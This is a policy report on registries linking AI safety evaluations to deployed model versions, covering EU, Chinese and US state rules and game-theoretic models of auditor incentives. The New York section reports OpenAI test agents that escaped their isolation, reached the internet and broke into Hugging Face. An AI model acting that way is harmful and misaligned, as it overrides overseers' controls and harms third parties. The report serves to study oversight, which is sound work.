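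Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that officials can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with little or no revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

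The Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

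In principle, an inspector with access to both the weights and the service could confirm that the service runs the evaluated version, which customers cannot do. The Act does not make this check routine or require the Office to publish the result. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. A software vendor that suspected a developer of documenting one version and serving another could report it there and prompt an investigation.

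In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". To recall a model, officials would have to specify which versions the order covers, and every company using the model would have to work out whether it had one of them. A public list of versions would make that much easier. Without one, a hospital would depend on its software vendor to tell it which version it had, and the vendor would depend on the developer.

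The filings can also be hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code lets developers decide what is relevant and how to describe it. When OpenAI measured the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes because a model that declines a task might be able to do it. If a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 10, OpenAI's rule gives a score of 90%, while a developer that counts refusals as failures would report 60%.

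OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed its choice. Martino Lena objects that the system card does not identify this as a judgement that another developer could have made differently. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, and require them to explain each one. A registry entry could record the same information in its field for the test.

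### China's filing numbers

China requires providers of many AI services to file with the government, and lets the public look up the result. Convergence Analysis traces the system to rules announced in 2021 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users. Within ten days of launching an algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company had to report its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. China later extended filing to software that generates images, sound and video, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots.

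The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a table of the generative AI services that have completed their filing. It lists each model's name, company, filing number and date. The Administration counted 302 services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model go through a simpler registration with a local office.

Since 2024 the Administration has also told providers to display the name and filing number of the model they use, prominently in the app or on its details page. A user can therefore find the number and look up the official record. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers display a logo for a similar purpose, but a logo does not identify a particular model's entry as a filing number can.

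The record found through that search confirms that a company completed the filing procedure, but it doesn't include the evaluator's name or any test results. The company can do the required safety assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under a technical document issued in 2024, assessors check the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content. Convergence Analysis considers China's registry primarily a tool for keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. A filing number is therefore poor evidence about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network.

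The number also does not identify a snapshot. Companies have to report changes to the information they filed and reassess a model after an important update, but the public table has no column for versions. If a company filed a service once and then released ten versions under the same name, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-chat, a user would see the same number throughout. An app could also display a genuine number while sending its users' questions to a different model. In the reseller tests described earlier, many services appeared to be running a different model from the one they advertised, and a displayed number would not have prevented that.

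The system also leaves out tools that a company develops for its own staff and does not offer to the public. A model that a Chinese hospital ran only for its doctors might have no number to check, even if it affected thousands of patients.

### California's SB 53

California has no register of models, but its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish reports on their own websites. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties.

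A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

These reports come close to the evaluation record described earlier, because the law ties test results to a particular release. But the law does not require a snapshot identifier, and a developer could probably describe how far outsiders were involved without naming them. If a report said only that "two external organisations tested the model for cyber capabilities", a bank could not look up who they were or what else they had approved.

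SB 53 also leaves developers to decide which changes to a model require a new report. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial enough. The term has no obvious meaning, so a developer could choose a strict rule or a loose one. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, and a developer with the same expectation might not publish a new report under the law.

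*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach. AI companies have much of the expertise, and early rules may turn out to be wrong, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check what the companies report. The paper also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, without which officials could verify little of what companies report.

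A customer comparing five developers would have to search five websites and read five differently arranged reports. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies similar gaps in OpenAI's proposal for federal transparency reports. The proposal does not specify the reports' fields, how often or where developers must file them, or who decides whether a redaction is justified. Khan suggests giving a regulator an unredacted copy so that it can check whether the public version is complete. California could do the same, and a shared filing site would give customers one place to search.

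### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its amended form on March 27, 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and has largely the same publication duties. The main difference for a registry is that large developers must register through the state's portal by January 1, 2027.

New York's portal registers companies, not model versions. A hospital that learned OpenAI had registered would still not know which version of GPT-6.2 Astra its software used, or whether anyone had evaluated that version. New York does have the office and filing system that a register of models like the one in the Carnegie plan would need.

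Developers also send safety reports to New York, but the public can't read them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes letting other states' officials see these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Because the platform exists, no legislature would have to pass a new law first.

Narayan is mainly concerned with models that developers use internally. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents could hack with their safeguards off. Most were running an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Transparency reports triggered by a public release would not have covered that model before the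 break-in. Sharing confidential reports could alert officials in other states to this kind of danger, but it would not help customers, who would have no access to the platform used to share them.

### State laws on outside audits

Under SB 53, developers must report how far outsiders were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a new or modified frontier model.

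An auditor who visits once a year mainly checks whether a developer follows the law and its own safety procedures. Between visits, the developer might release several models and update each several times, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A customer could therefore read a favourable audit and a transparency report on the developer's latest model without learning whether the auditor had examined that model. Developers could fix this by listing in each audit report the model versions, if any, that the auditor tested.

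A new California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Another, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

A register of auditors would help a customer check whether an auditor exists and may lawfully work in California. It would be much more useful if every evaluation record carried the auditor's registration number. The customer could then look up everything that auditor had approved, including models that later failed. This would require a list of evaluations, and neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, provides one.

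### The federal government

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the models performed in safety tests, according to Convergence Analysis. Officials would have received those results, but the order gave customers no way to look them up. The requirement ended when the order was repealed in January 2025.

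The administration has since built a voluntary system. A June 2026 order called for a framework under which the government would review certain powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework on August 1 but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

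A government might have good reasons to keep test results secret if they show how a model could help build a weapon. It is less clear why it should keep the review rules secret from customers, such as whether reviewers test the final weights or an early snapshot, and whether a later update requires another review. If the government announced that it had reviewed a model, nobody outside the chosen group could tell what that meant without knowing these rules.

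In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to several, which Stan lists in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

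The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31 and meet the deadline before anyone has examined a model. The accord could still make outside audits normal among the largest developers, which would give a registry more to record.

Proposals for binding federal law have focused on testing and audits. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI would have no power to block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. OpenAI also proposed annual outside audits. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had also released a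 draft bill, the Great American AI Act. No federal requirement to register models had taken effect by early December.

Federal law could also take away some of the information users now have. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working test methods, the state rules would disappear while the federal system was still years from functioning. Customers could then lose the transparency reports that California, New York and Illinois require, without getting a replacement. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state reporting duties until a federal filing system opens.

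### Voluntary evaluations by institutes and developers

The most detailed public evidence comes from evaluations that no register requires. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI test models before release by agreement with developers, so their coverage has gaps. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, according to Martino Lena, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. A customer who finds no AISI results for a model therefore can't assume that the institute saw no need to test it.

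These evaluators often describe their tests in detail without clearly identifying the version they tested. AISI's published results for Zero Energy give the number of runs, the conditions and a mistake in the setup, but the accounts of the work identify GPT-6.2 Astra only as a pre-release version. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of safety testing with partners that included AISI and CAISI, but the system card did not name the snapshot, so a customer can't link any of that testing to a version in the API.

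Developers could name the exact snapshot they tested without waiting for a law. Of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall surveyed, only Anthropic did this, although some of its results came from other snapshots. SB 53 requires nothing this precise, so Anthropic could stop doing it with its next model, and other developers don't have to do the same.

### The regime that comes nearest

The Illinois law, which is not yet in operation, comes closest to a registry linking each evaluation to the model people use. It requires a report on each new or modified model and a yearly outside audit, with rules for publishing the results. Among laws already in operation, California's SB 53 comes closest because it requires developers to publish assessments of a particular release and disclose how far outsiders took part.

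Neither law requires an exact identifier for the version, the name of whoever tested it, or evidence that the same version is now answering users. Adding the first two would take almost no effort. A legislature could require each report to give the snapshot name used in the API, the digest of the model's weights and the name of every outside evaluator. Evidence about the running service would take more work, because the developer would have to provide attestations or proofs, or let an inspector in.

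Other regimes have tried some of the missing parts. In China, people can easily use the number an app displays to find an official record. The AI Office can inspect a model and fine a developer that misleads the office. New York already has a portal where developers file. If New York added an entry for each version and made the evaluation section public, a hospital could at least find out whether anyone claimed to have tested the model it was using.

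## A mathematical model of users, developers and regulators

If customers use public evaluation records to avoid careless evaluators, evaluators have a reason to do careful work. Alalawi and colleagues modelled this incentive with evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy others who are doing better. Their equations show when such customers can keep evaluators honest, and when even a perfect registry would fail to do so.

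### The players and their payoffs

The game has three populations: users, developers and regulators. In each encounter, one member of each population makes a choice. The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or does not adopt it. The developer either complies with the safety rules or breaks them. The regulator, which may be a private auditor, is either diligent or lax. The table shows what each receives when the user adopts the system.

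| Developer | Regulator | User receives | Developer receives | Regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Diligent | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Lax | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Cuts corners | Diligent | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Cuts corners | Lax | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

A safe system is worth b_U to the user, and an unsafe one is worth εb_U. If ε is negative, the unsafe system does more harm than good. The developer earns b_P from the sale, pays c_P if it complies, and loses u if a diligent regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding of b_R only when a user adopts the system. It pays c_R to be diligent and a further v to punish a developer. If the user does not adopt the system, nobody earns anything, but a compliant developer still pays c_P and a diligent regulator still pays c_R.

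Alalawi and colleagues mostly set b_U, b_P and b_R to 4, u to 1.5, and c_P and v to 0.5. They compare a low cost of regulation (c_R = 0.5) with a high one (c_R = 5). These values are in arbitrary units and are not based on measurements.

The three populations change by imitation. In the version with infinitely large populations, the share making a choice grows or shrinks at the rate

share × (1 − share) × gain

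where the gain is the average payoff from that choice minus the average payoff from the alternative. A choice therefore spreads while its gain is positive.

In a second version, each population has 100 members. One member compares itself with another and copies the other's choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1d)), where d is how much more the other earns. For example, a lax regulator has a 59% chance of copying a diligent one that earns 3.5 more. Members also occasionally try the other choice at random, so luck matters more in this version.

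### Why regulators cut corners

Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, and z the share of regulators who are diligent. To find a regulator's gain from diligence, compare what it earns when diligent and when lax in each kind of encounter. If the user stays away or the developer complies, diligence costs c_R and brings in nothing extra. If the user adopts an unsafe system, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters, diligence also costs v. The average is

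regulator's gain = −c_R − x(1 − y)v

Both terms reduce a diligent regulator's payoff, so the gain is never positive. The funding b_R drops out because lax regulators receive it too. Diligence therefore dies out no matter how many regulators start out diligent.

Compliance dies out next. A developer's gain from compliance is

developer's gain = −c_P + uxz

because compliance saves it from punishment only when a user adopts its system and the regulator is diligent. Once z has fallen to zero, the gain is −c_P. A government could double the punishment u without changing this, because no regulator would impose it.

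Users gain b_U[y + ε(1 − y)] from trusting AI. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful (ε above zero), this gain is always positive, so everyone ends up using unsafe systems that nobody properly regulates. If unsafe AI is harmful (ε below zero), users eventually stay away.

### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

A government could pay a regulator a reward, b_fo, each time it catches an unsafe developer whose system a user has adopted. The regulator's gain becomes

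−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v)

This gain can be positive only while some developers cut corners. When all of them comply, y is 1 and the gain is −c_R again, so rewards cannot sustain a state in which everyone behaves well.

In one set of simulations, Alalawi and colleagues set c_R to 0.5 and b_fo − v to 1.5. If every user trusts, regulators then gain from diligence only while more than a third of developers are cutting corners, and developers gain from complying only while more than a third of regulators are diligent. This can produce an endless cycle. When many developers cut corners, more regulators become diligent and developers begin to comply. Regulators then find few offenders and become less diligent, and developers go back to cutting corners.

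In other runs, users never came to trust AI, and regulators and developers had no reason to behave well. Rewards produced no lasting trust in the populations of 100 if unsafe AI was harmful.

The paper also lists a state with trusting users, compliant developers and lax regulators as stable when unsafe AI is harmful. This appears to be a mistake, because under the developer's equation any developer in this state could gain c_P by not complying.

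### Trust that depends on the regulator

In the last version of the game, users know the regulator's reputation before they choose. A user with conditional trust adopts a system if its regulator is diligent and stays away if it is lax. Lax regulators therefore lose their funding. For each user with conditional trust, diligence now brings in b_R that a lax regulator would not receive, so the regulator's gain is

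−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

At full trust and full compliance, x and y are both 1, so the last term disappears and leaves b_R − c_R. Regulators therefore gain from being diligent if the funding exceeds the cost of diligence, even without government rewards. The developer's equation is unchanged. When all regulators are diligent, a developer's gain from complying is u − c_P, which is positive if the punishment exceeds the cost of complying.

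When regulation costs 0.5, the regulator gains 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 from diligence and the developer gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 from compliance. Neither has a reason to change, and users earn 4 instead of zero. When regulation costs 5, the regulator's gain from diligence is 4 − 5 = −1, so diligence declines even though every user rewards it.

In this game, reputation improves only the regulators' behavior. Developers comply because of the punishment u, and would never comply if u were zero. A private auditor that cannot fine anyone would fit the model only if its bad reports cost developers more than c_P, for example in lost sales.

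A population without trust can also stay that way. If x is zero, a diligent regulator loses c_R and a compliant developer loses c_P. A user who tries conditional trust finds only lax regulators, stays away, and earns zero, like everyone else. With low-cost regulation, no rewards and no compliant developers, diligence would benefit a regulator only if more than one user in seven trusted conditionally (0.5 ÷ 3.5).

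Small populations can get past this point because conditional trust has no disadvantage while regulators are lax, so it can spread by chance until regulators benefit from being diligent. This helps explain why the simulated populations of 100 reached full trust when regulation was cheap, whatever the size of the reward and whether or not unsafe AI was harmful.

When regulation was costly, conditional trust could reduce adoption. Users who would have accepted a somewhat useful but unsafe system rejected it because its regulator was lax. Large rewards made regulators somewhat more diligent, but again only as part of a cycle. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI and subsidise promising evaluators.

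### When only some users can match an evaluation to a model

Users in this last version either trust conditionally or stay away. Many real customers instead trust blindly, because they cannot tell which evaluation belongs to the model they are using. The calculation below is an illustration added for this report, using the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues.

Suppose that a share q of users can match each evaluation to the right model and refuse systems with a lax regulator. The rest adopt everything. All developers comply. A diligent regulator keeps every user and earns b_R − c_R. A lax one loses the users who can match but keeps the others, so it earns (1 − q)b_R. The gain from diligence is

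(b_R − c_R) − (1 − q)b_R = qb_R − c_R

Diligence pays if q exceeds c_R/b_R.

| Share of users who can match | Gain, cheap regulation | Gain, costly regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | −5 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| 12.5% | 0 | −4.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | −3 |
| 100% | 3.5 | −1 |

In the cheap case, it is enough if slightly more than one in eight users match evaluations to models. In the costly case, that share, q, would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible. A better registry can raise q, but it cannot make up for funding that is less than the cost of careful work.

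If funding depends on sales, q is better understood as a share of revenue than of people. A few banks, hospitals and software companies could then keep regulators diligent, which would benefit the millions of people who never look anything up.

The outcome changes if users stay away when they cannot match an evaluation to the model. Regulators still need q to exceed 12.5%, but developers now make fewer sales for which a regulator could punish them. Developers gain qu − c_P from complying, so complying benefits them only if q exceeds a third.

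### When checking costs money

In the original game, conditional trust doesn't reduce the user's payoff, but a real customer has to find the record, read it and confirm that it applies. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, studied a version in which each check does reduce the payoff. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and the user follows one of five policies. The table gives each policy's average payoff per round, calculated from their equations and settings.

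| User's policy | Safe developer, check costs 0.1 | Unsafe developer, check costs 0.1 | Safe developer, check costs 1 | Unsafe developer, check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round and stop adopting after an unsafe one | 3.9 | −0.18 | 3 | −1.08 |
| The same, but check less often after three safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.53 | −1.08 |
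| The same, but check less often after three unsafe rounds | 3.9 | −0.13 | 3 | −0.56 |

When checks are cheap, a user who checks loses little if the developer is safe and avoids most of the harm if it is unsafe. When each check has a price of 1, a user who checks every round does worse than one who never checks, even if the developer is unsafe.

Bashir and colleagues simulated large populations in which the penalty for unsafe development was only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. Low-cost checks led every developer to build safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe development. When it cost 1, many users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users eventually abandoned AI.

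The price at which developers stopped being safe depended on how users and developers learned. When they learned by trial and error instead of imitation, developers mostly stayed safe at a price of 1 but not at 2. With ten times as much random experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe at a price of 2, because some users kept checking.

The simulations support the case for a registry that customers' software can search automatically, because each check would take less effort. They also reveal a weakness in conditional trust. When every developer is safe, users who never check do best, which encourages people to stop checking. In the matching illustration, this would lower q, perhaps below the point at which diligence is worthwhile.

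Bashir and colleagues also find a stable state in which all developers are safe and no user checks, provided the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. But they build that penalty into the rules and leave out regulators who might fail to impose it, so they assume the regulatory diligence that Alalawi and colleagues set out to explain.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, put a price on information about developers. Users can pay for media reports that are right with probability a, follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss, or decide without any report. There is no regulator. If all users follow the paid reports, a developer's gain from safety is

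(2a − 1)b − c

where b is its benefit from a sale and c the cost of safety. With the values of 4 and 0.5 that Alalawi and colleagues use, safety pays if the reports are right more than 56.25% of the time. Users can therefore put pressure on developers without any fines if they know what an evaluation found as well as who carried it out.

In the simulations, cooperation collapsed if the reports were too unreliable or if the reports or safety cost too much. More expensive reports had to be more accurate to sustain cooperation. Users again had an incentive to stop paying for reports once developers were safe. For example, a report that is right 90% of the time and costs 0.2 leaves a user with 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.4 on average, while a user who trusts everyone gets 4.

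### When reputations are wrong or belong to someone else

Users may also act on a mistaken reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population to the model: commentators, such as journalists, who advise users. In one version, the commentators report on regulators. A commentator who pays to investigate is always right, and one who does not is wrong with probability p_w.

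If no commentator investigates, a diligent regulator keeps a share 1 − p_w of its users and a lax one wins a share p_w by mistake. At full trust and compliance, the gain from diligence is therefore

(1 − 2p_w)b_R − c_R

With low-cost regulation, diligence has a net benefit if p_w is below 43.75%. At 50%, the advice is worthless and diligence results in a loss of 0.5. With high-cost regulation, diligence has no net benefit even if the advice is perfect.

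In this model, commentators investigate only if the cost of investigating is less than p_w(b_I + c_w), where p_w is the probability that uninvestigated advice is wrong, b_I is what commentators gain from being right, and c_w is what they lose from being wrong. If p_w is 0.5, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile when b_I and c_w add up to more than 1, and one that costs 5 is worthwhile when they add up to more than 10. A registry could reduce the cost of investigating evaluators after a failure by showing who tested which version.

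In the other version, commentators report on developers. If their reports are accurate, developers build safe systems without help from regulators, who then become lax. This works while the commentators remain reliable, but if they stop investigating, there is no other safeguard.

A registry can also store an accurate reputation but attach it to the wrong evaluator. Balabanova and colleagues do not model this, but their original payoffs allow a simple estimate. Suppose a share e of lookups return the record of a regulator chosen at random. Users who make those lookups treat diligent and lax regulators alike, so users reward diligence only in the remaining share, 1 − e. A regulator then gains (1 − e)b_R − c_R from being diligent. Even if half of all lookups return a random record, this gain is still 1.5 in the case where c_R is low. Random mix-ups therefore do less damage than wrong verdicts,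 which lead users to reward lax regulators.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for governments to pay private regulators. A bounty, like the reward b_fo, pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

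Careful regulators in this model earn 1 less than careless ones before any incentive, and catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time. Careless regulators catch none. Developers can see how careful their regulator is before they choose how to behave. With an incentive of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

| How developers behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
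|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, careless regulators always earn more than careful ones. A careful regulator deters the behaviour it would have been paid to catch, so it bears the costs and gets no reward. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator does better when developers adapt to it, as in the last row, provided the incentive exceeds 1, the extra cost of being careful.

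Some regulators grow complacent even with the vigilant incentive, because careless regulators earn 1.2 and careful ones 0.2 when developers are always safe. In this model, stronger regulation can also do harm by slowing useful work for little benefit when the risks are low and cutting corners greatly speeds up development. The case for regulation is stronger if an AI disaster would also harm people outside the company.

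Conditional trust works like a vigilant incentive, because a regulator receives money when its developers behave safely and loses it when users learn that it has been lax. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can turn into a bounty if it gives its highest ratings to regulators that report the most unsafe behaviour. Such ratings would penalise an auditor whose careful work had made its clients safe, and would tempt others to exaggerate what they found.

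Both vigilant incentives and conditional trust depend on someone discovering what a regulator missed. For this reason, Bova and colleagues want governments to monitor developers independently. They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how often private regulators would detect unsafe behaviour.

### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the users, developers and regulators. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the original game's payoffs and ran both one-round and ten-round games. In each game, the same model played all three roles.

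In single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral players. GPT-4o players trusted and complied more, even when regulation was costly and the equations predicted failure. Mistral players mostly stopped trusting, and their developers and regulators cut corners, even when regulation was cheap. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one player a personality, such as cautious or aggressive, distrust and corner-cutting prevailed in most single-round games with either model.

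The models also behaved differently over ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while Mistral's usually cooperated less at first and more later. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflected both the payoffs and attitudes absorbed from their training data, but did not test this explanation. The experiments show that the predictions do not hold for every kind of player. They are weak evidence of how auditors and hospitals would behave, since two language models given the same incentives behaved differently.

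### From the game to a real registry

None of these studies measured a real registry. The equations show which incentives would be enough under stated assumptions, but not whether any country has them. The main unknown is whether careful evaluation costs less than an evaluator would lose by being careless. Alalawi and colleagues expect evaluations of frontier models to be expensive because they require a lot of computing power and scarce experts. The $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs excludes the cost of staff and of building the range.

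Real users can also switch to another AI system, and real developers can move to a country with weaker rules. Alalawi and colleagues left out both options, along with most of the competitive pressure on developers to release models quickly. Users in the game consider only their own benefit. A customer might be willing to use a model that helps strangers build weapons, and better information about evaluators would not change that customer's incentives.

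An auditor's incentives also depend on who pays it. In the game, regulators earn money when users adopt AI, so users can punish a lax regulator by declining to use AI. A private auditor may instead depend on fees from the developer it is judging, and Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably. If a lax auditor could earn an extra fee f, diligence at full trust and compliance would be more profitable than laxity only if b_R exceeded c_R + f. With cheap regulation, a fee above 3.5 would make laxity more profitable, even if every user consulted an accurate registry.

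## Turning evaluation records into a reputation for evaluators

The mathematical model assumes that users already know which regulators are diligent, but real customers have to judge evaluators by their past work. A registry would help by preserving what each evaluator said about an AI model version before anyone knew how that version would turn out. Someone would still have to compare those statements with later events, which is difficult because serious incidents are rare and many have nothing to do with what the evaluator tested.

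### Matching later events to earlier evaluations

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a bank. A scorer would take four steps to decide whether this counts against an evaluator.

1. Establish which version the criminal used, and with which safeguards and settings.

2. Look up every evaluation of that version published before the attack.

3. Compare the attack with the risks and conditions in each record, including the field for what the evaluator left out.

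4. Classify the outcome, and let the evaluator respond before it joins the evaluator's record.

The scorer can treat failed replications and withdrawn findings in much the same way.

| What the evaluator reported | What came to light later | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability under stated conditions | The same version has the capability under those conditions | Missed danger |
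| A dangerous capability | Equally thorough tests of the same version do not find it | False alarm |
| The risk was "not tested" | The model causes harm of that kind | Outside the test's scope |
| A finding about an early snapshot | The released version behaves differently | No error |
| Any finding | The evaluator withdraws it | Correction |

Some harms fall outside a test's scope because they happen before the model's final version exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The break-in should therefore not count against the reputation of an auditor that had approved one of OpenAI's released models.

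But if harms outside an evaluation's scope never counted, an evaluator could protect its score by testing very little. The scorer should therefore publish both how much each evaluator covers and how often it is right.

False alarms are hard to identify from incidents. If an evaluator finds a danger and the developer fixes it, no incident follows, and the warning may look mistaken. For example, a trouble-free release of Claude Opus 4 could not show whether Apollo's warning about the early snapshot had been right. That would require testing the same snapshot again.

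Correcting an error should hurt an evaluator's reputation less than missing a danger. AISI, for example, itself disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy range. If disclosing an error hurt an evaluator's reputation as much as having an outsider expose it, evaluators would have a reason to keep quiet.

Evaluators could also give probabilities, which a scorer can grade with the Brier score, a method from weather forecasting:

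score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator privately thinks there is a 30% chance that later testers will get a model to complete a certain attack. If it says 30%, it can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it says 0% to please the developer, it can expect 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30. Over many forecasts, an evaluator gets its best score by saying what it believes.

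### Why incidents alone are too few

Suppose 2% of the models that a careful evaluator approves later cause a serious incident, compared with 5% for a careless one. The number of evaluations needed from each to tell them apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 2% and 5%, n is about 585. By then the careful evaluator would have about 12 incidents on its record and the careless one about 29.

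No evaluator of frontier models is likely to reach that number soon. According to The Next Web, the US government's testing centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers never released. After exactly 40, a careful evaluator would have a 45% chance of a spotless record, and a careless one a 13% chance. Fewer evaluations are published. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes public reporting by governments as uncommon and limited, with AISI the main exception, and says that contracts often restrict what private evaluators can disclose.

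The number of models is another limit. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by June 2025, about an eighteenth of 585. An evaluator could raise its total by counting each test on a model separately, but those results would not be independent, because one careless habit could compromise them all.

A scorer with fewer records can still catch evaluators that fail very often. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 20% rate takes about 44 evaluations per evaluator. Detecting a 5% rate takes about 233 evaluations when a single evaluator is compared with a fixed standard of 2% instead of with another evaluator.

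Incident rates can mislead even in a large sample if evaluators test different mixes of models. Suppose evaluator A tests 20 high-risk models, of which 4 cause incidents, and 80 low-risk models, of which 2 do. Evaluator B tests 80 high-risk models, of which 12 cause incidents, and 20 low-risk models, of which none do. B has a lower incident rate than A for both high-risk models (15% against 20%) and low-risk models (0% against 2.5%), yet its overall rate is 12% and A's is 6%. Ranking evaluators by overall rate would penalize B for testing more high-risk models.

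### Models with planted flaws

A scorer can learn much faster by giving evaluators models whose flaws it already knows. Each evaluator must test about 29 flawed models for the scorer to distinguish one that finds 90% of planted flaws from one that finds 60%. The test also needs sound models, because an evaluator that called every model flawed would catch all the flawed ones.

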